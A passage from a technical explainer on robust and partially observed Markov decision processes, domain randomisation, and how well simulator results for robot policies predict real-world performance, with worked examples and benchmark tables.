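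A radius of 0.1 is also too coarse for many purposes. For the machine whose model includes no failures, this radius allows a 5 per cent chance of stopping at every step, which lowers the worst-case value from 10 to 6.9 at γ = 0.9. A radius of 0.01 lowers it only to 9.57 but requires 100 times as many visits, or about 86 million for the 100-square grid.

### Sharing evidence between transitions

The planner needs less data when many transitions depend on the same few unknowns. If the same ice covers all four steps of the ledge, a fall on any step is evidence about the others, so the planner can pool the counts.

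Schnitzer and colleagues use a related idea for systems made of parts. One of their examples is a network of computers in which each machine's chance of failing depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. Ten machines, each either up or down, have 1,024 joint states. If the machines form a ring, each has two neighbours, and the planner needs only eight distributions per machine for a given action, or 80 in all, each with only two outcomes.

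Combining the parts again can bring back impossible combinations. In an example from the paper, one probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and an independent one between 0.1 and 0.3. These could be the failure probabilities of two machines. The simplest method multiplies the limits to get a separate range for each joint outcome. These ranges allow an 18 per cent chance that both machines fail and, at the same time, a 24 per cent chance that only the second one does. Added together, they give the second machine a 42 per cent chance of failing, which is above its limit of 30 per cent.

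The paper's remedy, McCormick relaxation, adds linear constraints that relate each joint probability to the individual machines' failure probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues compared it on seven benchmarks with the simple method and an exact calculation. Higher values are better in the three benchmarks below.

| Benchmark | States | Exact value | Simple ranges | McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
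| Aircraft collision avoidance | 11,153 | 0.73 in 2,536 s | 0.65 in 6 s | 0.73 in 44 s |
| Drone | 262,144 | 0.69 in 2,126 s | 0.63 in 90 s | 0.69 in 191 s |
| Stock trading | 12,481 | 25.43 in 68 s | 17.60 in 16 s | 25.43 in 68 s |

McCormick relaxation matched the exact value to two decimal places on all seven benchmarks, while the simple ranges differed from it by 8 to 36 per cent. On stock trading, the simple ranges lowered the guaranteed value by more than a quarter because they included combinations that couldn't happen.

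The savings in data were larger. On the aircraft benchmark, a planner that ignored the structure used a million simulated trajectories to reach a particular guarantee at 99.99 per cent confidence. With structure and McCormick relaxation, 60,000 were enough. Using the simple ranges took 100,000, and using L1 balls took 300,000.

These savings depend on the real system having the structure that the planner assumes. If all ten machines share a power supply, they can fail together in a way that the factored set rules out, and more data on individual machines won't reveal this. The benchmarks can't test for it because their simulated systems have the assumed structure.

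### Guarantees for environments not yet seen

The two-line proof applies to one fixed system, but a drone meets different wind every day. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) treats each day's conditions as a draw from an unknown distribution. It uses data from a sample of days to bound the chance that the drone performs worse than guaranteed on a new day, without requiring a set that contains every possible day's conditions.

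For most of their benchmarks, the researchers sampled 600 environments, trained a policy on 300 of them and checked it on the other 300. For each of the second 300, they learned an interval model from up to a million trajectories and calculated the policy's worst-case value. The lowest of these values became the guarantee. If the policy did worse than the guarantee in more than about 1.5 per cent of all environments, a random sample of 300 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing all of those environments. The paper's limit is higher, at 2.7 per cent, because a few of the 300 learned models may be wrong.

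For the drone, the guarantee was a 71 per cent chance of reaching the target without a crash. The policy did worse than this in 0.3 per cent of 1,000 new environments. Across all six benchmarks, this rate was between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, far below the limit. A user can also discard the worst few environments to get a higher guarantee, but this increases the risk of falling below it. With ten discarded, the limit rose to 7.5 per cent for the five benchmarks with 300 checking environments, and the observed rates were 2.6 to 5.7 per cent.

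The certificate applies to any policy, however the engineer obtained it. The 2024 paper uses it both for worst-case planners and for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The certificate is therefore evidence about a finished policy rather than about the merits of worst-case planning.

The guarantee requires a new assumption, that future environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A drone certified on summer days has no guarantee for the winter. In the experiments, the assumption held because the same program generated both the 600 sampled environments and the 1,000 new ones.

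### Finite models that cover a continuous machine

A real drone moves continuously rather than from square to square. Formal abstraction divides its range of positions and speeds into cells and uses its equations of motion to calculate a range of probabilities for each move between cells. Suilen and colleagues include abstraction among the uses of robust MDPs. No other way of building an uncertainty set comes as close to proving that the set contains the real machine's behavior.

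A robot moves along a corridor divided into cells one metre long. When commanded to move one metre to the right, it lands anywhere within half a metre of the intended spot, with equal probability. From the left edge of a cell, it has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the next cell and otherwise stays in the same cell. From the middle, it is certain to reach the next cell. From the right edge, the chance is 50 per cent again, and otherwise it overshoots. The abstraction therefore gives a probability of 0.5 to 1 for reaching the next cell, 0 to 0.5 for staying and 0 to 0.5 for overshooting. These ranges cover every starting point in the cell, so a plan's worst-case value is a lower bound on its value for the continuous robot.

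The robot's exact position within a cell varies between visits, and so does its true probability of reaching the next cell. The proof must therefore allow a different model at every step, as rectangular sets already do. Zouitine and colleagues cite Iyengar's result that, for policies that depend only on the current state, the worst-case value is the same whether the adversary keeps one model or changes it at every step. The proof relies on the same independence that made the planner too pessimistic about the icy ledge.

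The proof covers the equations, and someone still has to show that the machine obeys them. The noise distribution must also be right, and if engineers estimate it from data, the guarantee holds only at some confidence level. The controller must know which cell the robot is in, and the task must be one that the cells can describe, such as reaching certain cells and avoiding others. The guarantee no longer applies if the battery sags or a gust falls outside the modelled noise.

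Finer cells give tighter guarantees. With cells ten centimetres long, the chance of landing in any fixed stretch of the corridor varies by at most 0.1 across a starting cell. But the number of cells multiplies with every dimension. The largest model in the 2026 benchmark table, the drone, has 262,144 states. An abstraction with that many cells could divide each axis into 64 parts if it tracked only the drone's position in space, or eight parts if it also tracked velocity. Adding orientation and rate of rotation would bring the total to twelve dimensions and leave fewer than three parts per axis, probably too few to tell gentle banking from a dangerous roll.

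## Hidden state, memory and changing conditions

A worst-case guarantee from a finite model requires the controller to identify the system's current state. Real controllers often have only sensor readings that fit several states. The planner then needs a richer model, and the best policy usually needs memory.

### A running car with a hidden fault

The car in the earlier example was either running or broken, and its owner could see which. Suppose that a running car breaks down in 2 per cent of months if its drive belt is sound and in 20 per cent if the belt is worn. Servicing was worthwhile above a breakdown rate of just under 8 per cent, so an owner who could see the belt would service the car only when the belt was worn. The actual owner can't follow this policy, because a driver can't tell from the driver's seat whether the belt is worn.

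A partially observed MDP (POMDP) adds two things to an MDP: a list of possible observations, and a table with the chance of each observation in each state. The policy no longer receives the state. It has to choose actions from the history of past actions and observations, which a planner can condense into a belief, the probability of each state given that history. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, give the standard update after an action a and an observation o:

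b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | a, s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

b is the old belief, T gives the transition probabilities and Z gives the observation probabilities. The sum over old states s carries the belief forward one step. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The ∝ sign means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the sum gives a 20 per cent chance that the belt is worn. Worn belts rattle in 60 per cent of months and sound ones in 10 per cent. If the owner hears a rattle, the weights are 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for worn and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for sound, so the chance she assigns to a worn belt rises to 60 per cent. After a quiet month it falls to 10 per cent. Her expected breakdown rate is 12.8 per cent after a rattle and 3.8 per cent after a quiet month, so a reasonable rule is to service the car after a rattle. If she ignored the noise, she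 would expect a rate of 5.6 per cent and always drive on without servicing the car.

When all the probabilities are known, the belief is all a planner needs from the history. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) restates the result that a POMDP is then equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs even for a car with two kinds of belt. A worst-case planner also lacks exact probabilities for updating its belief. If worn belts might rattle in anything from 30 to 60 per cent of months, the same rattle implies a belief of anywhere from 43 to 60 per cent that the belt is worn.

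Engineers sometimes run a policy made for full observation anyway by giving it the most likely state. At a belief of 43 per cent, the most likely state is a sound belt, so the policy drives on with a breakdown rate of 9.7 per cent. Kraske and colleagues note that such policies tend to do worse when they rely on noisy observations.

### Two doors, ten tries

An agent chooses between two identical doors ten times. One door adds 10 points to its score and the other subtracts 10. The agent doesn't know which is which, but the good door is the same every time.

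Memory helps here for the same reason as in Grand-Clément's example with two actions and two models. An agent with memory can choose the first door by coin toss and use the good door for the other nine tries, so its expected total is 90 whichever door is good. The best expected total an agent without memory can guarantee is 0, which it gets by tossing a coin every time.

Now suppose that an opponent chooses which door is good before every try. The opponent knows the agent's policy and everything that has happened, but not how the agent's next coin toss will land. The opponent can hold any agent to 0, even one with memory, by placing the good door at random. The agent can still secure 0 by tossing a coin each time.

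An agent that planned for the fixed door does much worse than 0 here. If it always returns to the last good door, the opponent can move the good door after every try, so the agent loses nine times in a row and its guaranteed 90 becomes an expected −90. A benchmark that keeps the door in place within each episode would not reveal this, however many episodes the experimenter ran.

### When the opponent has to commit

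Bovy and colleagues extend the game between the agent and nature to robust POMDPs and make explicit two assumptions that earlier work often left unstated. The first is stickiness, which determines when nature's choices become fixed. Full stickiness corresponds to the static game, in which nature keeps one model, and zero stickiness corresponds to the dynamic game. The second is the order of play, which determines whether nature sees the agent's current action before choosing.

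Both assumptions change what the agent at the doors can guarantee:

| Nature's choice | Agent | Nature chooses before the agent's pick | Nature chooses after seeing the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for all ten tries | With memory | 90 | 80 |
| Fixed for all ten tries | Without memory | 0 | −10 |
| New at every try | With or without memory | 0 | −100 |

The agent loses once and wins nine times if nature sees only the first pick and must then keep its choice, but it never wins if nature sees every pick.

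Bovy and colleagues illustrate stickiness with a delivery drone. A dented blade gives the drone an unknown but constant drift, which calls for full stickiness. Wind calls for zero stickiness because it keeps changing. One intermediate case is a city that tries several positions for its no-fly-zone monitors before settling on one.

Iyengar's result is that stickiness doesn't affect the best guarantee when the state is fully observed and the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. The two-door example doesn't meet the second condition, because one door is good exactly when the other is bad. Bovy and colleagues show that stickiness can matter even with a rectangular set if some of the state is hidden. In their example, the best guarantee is 66⅔ with full stickiness and 65½ with none, a much smaller difference than in the two-door example.

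In their fully observed but non-rectangular example, the order of play makes a large difference. If nature moves first, it sets an unknown probability to 0.5 and the agent can guarantee 150. If nature moves second, it sets the probability to 0.1 after one action and 0.9 after the other, and the agent can guarantee only 30.

These distinctions make published guarantees hard to compare. Of the six earlier methods that Bovy and colleagues classify, four assume zero stickiness with the agent moving first, and two assume full stickiness with nature moving first. One of the four, Saghafian (2018), addresses a problem with one fixed, unknown model, but its algorithm plans against a nature that can keep changing the model. Such a planner's guarantee still holds for the dented drone, because a nature that can change its choice can also repeat it, but the guarantee may be lower than necessary. A planner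 that assumes full stickiness has no guarantee in changing wind.

In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) prove a closer link with games for (s,a)-rectangular sets when the set of distributions for each state and action has finitely many corners. They split each step into two turns, in which the agent picks an action and the opponent then picks a corner of the set for that state and action. For example, if the chance of a fall lies between 0.02 and 0.10, the corners are these two values, and an opponent who picks each half the time produces a chance of 0.06.

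The translation works in both directions and preserves the distribution of returns, up to a constant factor, whereas the earlier result of Bovy and colleagues matched only expected returns. Planners can therefore use it for goals other than expected return, such as the average return in the worst 5 per cent of runs. It covers only an opponent who sees each action and chooses again at every step, so it can represent the changing wind but not the lasting damage to the blade.

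Latha and colleagues also show that when these problems use total reward without a time limit, no algorithm can always decide whether the best guarantee exceeds a given number, even when the probabilities are known exactly. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best guarantee as closely as desired. Experimenters can check results from a fully observed grid against an exact answer, but they may be unable to compute one for a small test with hidden state.

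### What memory does for domain randomisation

Domain randomisation gives the agent a problem much like the fixed door, because the agent doesn't know which simulator the trainer has drawn for the episode. Chen and Hu model this as a latent MDP, in which the agent sees the full state but not which simulator it is in. Their idealised trainer finds the policy with the highest average return over M equally likely simulators, and this policy may use the whole history.

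They then bound the sim-to-real gap, which here is the policy's shortfall in the simulator that matches the real system. The first part of their argument is short:

1. Suppose some policy is within C points of the best attainable return in every simulator. Call it the base policy.
2. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C. No shortfall is negative, so the shortfall in any one simulator is at most M × C.

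In the door example, M is 2 and the coin-tossing agent with memory always scores 10 short of the perfect 100, so the limit is 2 × 10 = 20. The trained policy can reach this limit. An agent that always tries the left door first also averages 90, but it scores only 80 when the right door is good, which is 20 short. The two agents are equal under the average-case objective, but a worst-case planner would choose the coin-tossing agent.

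The rest of the proof constructs good base policies. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one state and action, the base policy can visit these revealing places, rule out the simulators that don't fit and then act optimally. Most of the loss comes early, and the sim-to-real gap grows only about as fast as log³H, where H is the number of steps in an episode. If some simulators are too similar to tell apart, the bound is

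gap ≤ constant × D √(M³ H log(MH)).

The diameter D is how many steps the agent needs on average to get from any state to any other by the quickest policy. Per step, this loss shrinks roughly as 1/√H. Chen and Hu also show that, for some sets of simulators, every policy has a gap of order √H. Without memory, the loss per step may not shrink. For example, the memoryless agent at the doors stays 10 points per try below the best possible return, however long it plays.

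The bound describes a trend and is of little use as a forecast. With ten simulators and a diameter of ten steps, and taking the unstated constant as 1, it falls below the largest possible gap, H, only in episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps. It also depends on several conditions:

- The real system is one of the simulators, and it doesn't change during the episode.
- The agent can recover from any mistake, since the diameter is finite. If choosing one door locked the other, an agent that chose badly would learn which door was good too late to use it. Chen and Hu prove that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to H.
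- The set of simulators is finite, or training has a real chance of drawing a simulator close to the real system in which the policy earns a similar return. Otherwise the gap can again grow in proportion to H.
- Training finds the policy with the best average return, which real training only approximates.

The base policy's return is within C of the best return in every simulator, so the highest worst-case value is at most C below the best return in the hardest simulator. A worst-case planner's loss in the easier simulators has no such limit.

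### Finite-memory controllers for families of models

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, optimise a policy's worst-case performance and its use of memory together. Each problem is a family of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions or rewards. The true POMDP is fixed but unknown, as in the first version of the doors. The policy is a finite-state controller with a few memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node.

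The RFPG algorithm alternates between two steps. First, a formal verification tool finds the family member on which the current controller does worst, taking advantage of the fact that many members share most of their transitions. The algorithm then adjusts the controller to do better on that member. It repeats these steps until time runs out and keeps the best controller it has found, but can't guarantee that this is the best possible one.

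In one small grid, wind sometimes blows the agent south, and an obstacle may be in any of three places. The agent can't see where it is, only whether the obstacle is in its current row. A controller made for one obstacle position averages at least one collision in at least one of the other two. RFPG found a controller with two memory nodes whose worst result is equivalent to a 2 per cent chance of a single collision.

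For the main experiments, the researchers drew ten variants from each of six larger families, trained controllers on those ten, and calculated each controller's worst result across the whole family. They repeated this with ten different draws. The four baselines paired each of two ordinary POMDP methods, the SAYNT solver and plain gradient ascent, with each of two ways of handling the ten variants. The first solved each variant separately and kept the controller with the best worst-case result. The second merged the variants into one problem that starts by drawing a variant at random, which is the average-case objective that Chen and Hu analyse.

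In the table, 1 is the score of RFPG when trained on the whole family, higher is better, and the margins are standard errors.

| Family | What varies | Variants | Best of the four baselines | RFPG trained on ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 10 by 10 grid | Positions of two obstacles | 81 | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
| Network | Packets and time slots | 140 | 1.07 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.01 |
| Avoid | Starting places and behaviour of patrols | 1,600 | 1.10 ± 0.43 | 1.23 ± 0.39 |
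| Rover | Battery, task success and energy use | About 6,000 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Obstacles, 8 by 8 grid | Positions of five obstacles | About 12,000 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.04 |
| Power manager | Switching speed, visibility of the queue, traffic | About 131,000 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |

Galesloot and colleagues conclude that RFPG generalises much better than the baselines in every environment except Network. But it beats the best baseline by a large margin only on the power manager. The difference on Rover is small, and the differences on Avoid and both obstacle grids are within the noise. Some of the weaker baselines may have scored badly because they ran out of time, since any method that took more than an hour received the score of a random policy.

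In one run on the 8 by 8 grid, RFPG's worst score on the ten variants was −149, against −173 for the baseline, gradient ascent on the merged problem. Over the whole family, the two scored −220 and −230. RFPG stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 24 points to 10. The −149 didn't hold as a guarantee beyond the ten variants, as one would expect when they leave out most of the family. Averaged over all ten draws, the baseline's score was 68 per cent of RFPG's on the training variants and about 96 per cent over the whole family.

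Training on the whole family improved the scores on the three largest families but not reliably on the smaller ones. A version of RFPG that trained on randomly chosen members instead of the worst ones, much like domain randomisation, was competitive on Network. It was clearly worse on the power manager, where its scores fluctuated widely during training. This is direct evidence that searching for the worst case can help when a family is very large and a random draw is likely to miss the difficult members.

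The "unseen" variants use new settings of parameters that the researchers had already chosen to vary, so these tests don't cover environments outside the family. In AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025), Galesloot writes that the results come from simulated domains with discrete spaces and that real-world deployment will require handling continuous ones.

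### Drift and delay

RFPG and the theory of domain randomisation both assume that conditions stay the same during an episode. If a system drifts, the same state and action can have different consequences in January and June, which breaks the Markov assumption. A modeller can sometimes restore the assumption by adding the cause of the drift to the state. For example, if breakdowns become more likely as the belt wears, adding the belt's wear to the state makes their probability depend only on the current state again. This makes the model larger and adds a variable that the owner can't see.

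In the door example, suppose the good door has a 10 per cent chance of switching sides between tries, whatever the agent does. Returning to the last good door then earns an average of 8 points a try after the first, or 72 in total. A planner that assumes the door can move freely between tries would toss a coin each time and earn 0. If the planner knows that the door can move at most once, returning to the last good door guarantees 70. Knowing a limit on drift can therefore help a planner far more than protecting against every possible change.

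Sensors also drift. Kraske and colleagues take a finished policy and look for the largest error in the observation probabilities at which its worst-case value stays above a chosen threshold. Since that value can only fall as the permitted error grows, they can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible errors. Suppose the good door is placed at random before each try and a sensor points to it correctly 90 per cent of the time. An agent that follows the sensor earns 80 over ten tries. If it needs at least 50, the sensor's accuracy can fall by 15 percentage points, to 75 per cent.

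The permitted error can be fixed for each state and action (full stickiness) or change with the history (zero stickiness). Kraske and colleagues prove that, for a finite-state controller, errors that depend on the controller's memory node are as damaging as errors that depend on the full history. This makes the changing version solvable in polynomial time, while their method for the fixed version can take exponential time. An engineer could use the result as a limit for recalibration if someone can measure how far the sensor has drifted.

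Delayed observations also break the Markov assumption. If observations arrive three steps late, the latest reading describes the system as it was three steps ago, and the current state also depends on the three actions taken since then. The planner can include those actions in the state, but on a grid of 100 squares with four moves this increases the number of states from 100 to 6,400. A delay of unknown or varying length requires still more states, and its effect on a real robot has to be measured.

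Drift and delay together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. With a fixed door and results that arrive two tries late, the agent has to guess three times and its guarantee falls from 90 to 70. With the 10 per cent switching chance as well, each result is three tries old when the agent uses it, and the expected total falls to about 36. The loss is 18 points from drift alone, 20 from delay alone and 54 from both together, so a benchmark that tests them separately can seriously underestimate the loss in a system that has both.

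## How transfer is tested and measured

Before deploying a policy, engineers put it through a series of tests. Each test usually includes more of the real system than the last and costs more per run.

### Five levels of test

| Level | What changes | What stays fixed | A failure it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out disturbances, same simulator | Settings such as friction, lighting or starting position | The physics engine, the list of states and the scoring rule | The policy exploits an error in the physics |
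| Different simulator | The physics engine, the graphics and often the objects | Simplifications that both simulators share | Parts wear out, if neither simulator models wear |
| Emulation | Real programs on virtual machines replace modelled ones | Scripted users and attackers, virtual hardware | A switch overheats, or an employee plugs in his own router |
| Limited physical or live trials | Real hardware, sensors and contact | The site, the supervision and a short test period | A fault appears once in a thousand runs, or after two winters |
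| Service data | Whatever changes in normal use | The policy in use | A hazard that hasn't occurred yet |

Researchers can easily run thousands of tests in the same simulator, and these can find real weaknesses. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and used it to test π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Covering the camera on the robot's wrist cut the model's success rate to 2 per cent, while changing the brightness of the lights had little effect. An older model, π0, trailed π0.5 by 14 percentage points with most wordings of the instruction but by less than one point with phrases common in the training data, so the gap between two models can change a lot within one simulator.

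Testing in a second simulator can show that a result depends on the first. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action (VLA) models in three simulators and on a real robot arm. When the researchers changed the appearance of the scene, π0-FAST came second in the simulator VLA-Arena but last in another, SIMPLER. The simulator results alone could not show which ranking would match the real arm, where π0-FAST also came last.

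Emulation matters most for computer networks, because real software has bugs and timeouts that the author of a simulator may never have thought of.

Even physical trials can omit real-world difficulties. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested a small wheeled robot in a single room with cardboard obstacles. Position estimates from the robot's own wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres, so the researchers added a laser scanner that reduced the error to about 7 centimetres. The trial therefore couldn't show how the robot's policies would perform with poor positioning.

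Data from deployed systems reflect real operating conditions, but they record only what happened under the policy in use. If hospital staff override a planner whenever its advice looks dangerous, the records will contain few outcomes of its worst decisions, and the planner will look safer than it is.

### Three measures of agreement

To find out whether a simulator predicts real performance, testers usually score several policies in both places and calculate how well the two lists agree. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line. If policy i scores xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, it is

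r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

Kadian and colleagues call this the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. It is 1 when the data fall exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

The Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the policies. With n policies and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's rank in simulation and its rank in reality.

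Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV) also accounts for how serious ranking errors are. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference between their real-world scores and its own. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 is best.

The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, for five policies on a real robot and in three simulators.

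| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Policy B | 75 | 90 | 60 | 87.5 |
| Policy C | 45 | 55 | 65 | 72.5 |
| Policy D | 40 | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Policy E | 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Pearson r | – | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Spearman ρ | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| MMRV | – | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 |

For simulator 1, the averages are 60 in simulation and 50 in reality. The products of the deviations add up to 3,525, and the squared deviations add up to 4,050 and 3,250, so r = 3,525 / √(4,050 × 3,250) = 0.97. Four of the five policies are ranked one place too high or too low, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. Each of the four swapped places with a policy only 5 points away, so the MMRV is (4 × 0.05)/5 = 0.04.

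Simulator 2 has the same rank correlation but reverses the order of two policies that are 30 points apart, so its MMRV is six times as high. Someone who used it to choose between B and C would pick C, which performs 30 points worse.

Simulator 3 gets a perfect result on all three measures, even though it halves every difference between policies and gives policy E a success rate of 55 per cent instead of 10. A rank correlation or an MMRV is therefore evidence about whether the ranking of methods carries over. Pearson's r adds some information about the relative sizes of the differences between methods, but none about their scale. None of the three can show that a guaranteed minimum holds, because a simulator can overstate every score and still get a perfect result on all of them.

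### The robot that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues tested whether the results of a 2019 navigation contest, held entirely in the Habitat simulator, would hold on a real robot. They trained nine models with different sensors and different simulator settings during training. They then scanned their test room in 3D so that each model could attempt the same routes in the room and in its virtual copy. Each model attempted five routes in each of three layouts, three times per route, which made 45 real runs and 45 simulated ones. The nine models made 810 runs in total, and the 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

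They measured success and success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives a failed run 0 and lowers a successful run's score for detours. With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

Part of the cause was a flaw in how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. But the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something.

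The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Agreement was best with sliding off and no movement error.

| | Contest settings | Chosen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated SPL (real average 0.57) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

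Real robots make movement errors, so it is odd that the best setting had none. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of these errors may not have matched the real ones.

A more serious problem is that they chose the settings using the same nine models and real runs that produced the "after" figures. Nine points is also a small sample, so an approximate 95 per cent interval around 0.875 runs from 0.50 to 0.97, even before allowing for having picked the best of 22.

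The researchers also ran the nine models in Gibson, a large set of scanned homes and offices, which allows a rough check on other buildings. Calculated from the paper's published averages, the correlation between simulated SPL in Gibson and real SPL in the test room is 0.74 with sliding on and 0.24 with it off. Both figures are very uncertain, but they don't suggest that the improvement extended beyond the virtual copy of the test room. Removing sliding was clearly right, since no real robot moves that way, but the increase to 0.844 is much weaker evidence of how well Habitat would predict performance elsewhere.

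### Why the 2026 robot studies disagree

More recent studies of robot arms report anything from near-perfect agreement to almost none. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which reports near-perfect agreement, compared methods that train a robot partly on videos of people doing the task. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which reports almost none, analysed videos from RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated and a real version.

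| Study | Who ran it | What it compared | Was the simulator fitted to the real tests? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | The simulator's builders, at Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and Toyota Research Institute | Four methods on four tasks | Yes, with rebuilt scenes and some tuned friction | r = 0.97 without human videos, 0.89 with them |
| Kim and colleagues | The simulator's builders, at the Allen Institute for AI and four universities | Policies for picking up objects, against 752 real tests | No, the scenes were not copies of the test sites | r = 0.96, ρ = 0.98 |
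| *A Practical Recipe* | Users of three existing simulators | Five policies on up to nine tasks, with 1,115 real runs | Partly, with matched skills and success criteria | Average ρ = 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues | A team that assesses robots from video | Nine models | Partly, with six tasks in common | ρ = 0.18 to 0.58 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of coefficient. The 0.18 is a rank correlation for maximum progress, the furthest point each run reached, as judged by an AI model from the video. The Pearson correlation, calculated from the same published scores, is 0.75. It is much higher because π0.5 leads by a wide margin in both settings, and it falls to 0.32 when π0.5 is excluded. Results in RoboDojo's simulator correctly identified π0.5 as the clear winner but predicted the order of the other eight poorly.

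The ranking of those eight models in real runs is uncertain because each succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The published percentages fit a total of 170 runs for most models. If so, the second-placed model had eight successes and the two tied for sixth had three each, so repeating the trials could easily change the order. The full simulated and real benchmarks also share only six tasks, so the low correlations partly reflect different tasks. For success rate alone, ρ is 0.58.

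In the H2RBench study, the mixture of tasks probably makes agreement between simulation and the real world look better than it is. Xiao and colleagues pooled 16 results, one for each method on each task, and some tasks are much harder than others. In simulation, with human videos, the average success rate was 65 per cent for putting a mug on a plate and 13 per cent for fitting a ring onto a peg. A forecast that ignored the methods and used only the four task averages would have a correlation of 0.85 with the 16 simulated scores. A simulator could do well on the pooled measure just by having the same easy and hard tasks as the real world. Agreement within a single task was sometimes poor. For stacking bowls with human videos, the MMRV was 0.17.

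Xiao and colleagues also trained separate policies for the simulator and the robot, the first on simulated demonstrations and the second on real ones. Their result can help an engineer choose a training method, but they did not transfer any trained policy from the simulator to the robot.

Kim and colleagues report the most convincing of the high correlations, because their real scores came from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced programme of robot tests, rather than from a room that the simulator copied. However, the π models learned mainly from real data and were then tested in the simulator without further training, so transfer ran from the real world to the simulator. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit its flaws, as the wall-sliding models did, so it may transfer less well. The high correlation also applies only to picking. The correlations for opening and closing things were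 positive too, but they came from fewer real runs and had wider error bars.

A simulator can also predict real rankings well under one kind of change but not under another. In *A Practical Recipe*, VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the researchers reworded the instructions (ρ = 1), but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when they changed the scene's appearance (ρ = 0). With five policies, a random order reaches a ρ of at least 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time, so single results of this kind should be treated with caution.

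REALM, the simulator with the best average, improved from 0.70 to 0.875 after the researchers gave the policies a little extra training in it. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training. As with Habitat, the researchers needed the real results to find the best setting, so a developer with no real runs couldn't have known how many demonstrations to use.

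### High correlations can hide the worst case

All these coefficients compare average scores, and a rare condition has little effect on an average. Suppose gusts occur in 5 per cent of runs, and the simulator wrongly models them as harmless. The table gives invented success rates for five policies.

| Policy | Simulator, any weather | Real, calm | Real, gusts | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
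| A | 90 | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 20 | 77.0 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 40 | 68.5 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 80 | 51.5 |

The simulated and real averages lie on a straight line, so r = 1, ρ = 1 and the MMRV is 0. But if each policy is scored by its result in its worst weather, the correlation is −0.92. An engineer who used this simulator to find the policy with the best worst case would choose A, which always fails in gusts, instead of D.

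*A Practical Recipe* ranks four kinds of disturbance by how much they hurt each policy, on a scale from 0 for the least damaging to 1 for the most. On a real robot arm, unfamiliar objects were the most damaging (1.00), followed by new layouts (0.68). REALM ranked these two in the same order. In VLA-Arena, new layouts scored 1.00 and unfamiliar objects only 0.30, so an engineer who used it to decide what to protect against would have prioritized the wrong disturbance. Even REALM's result concerns average success under broad kinds of disturbance, which is quite different from performance under the worst model in an uncertainty set.

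Real trials can't easily fill the gap, because ruling out a rare failure takes many runs. If a policy fails with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 15 runs without a failure, p is 18 per cent. The last column below uses the six minutes that Kadian and colleagues needed for each real run.

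| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Time at six minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 1.5 hours |
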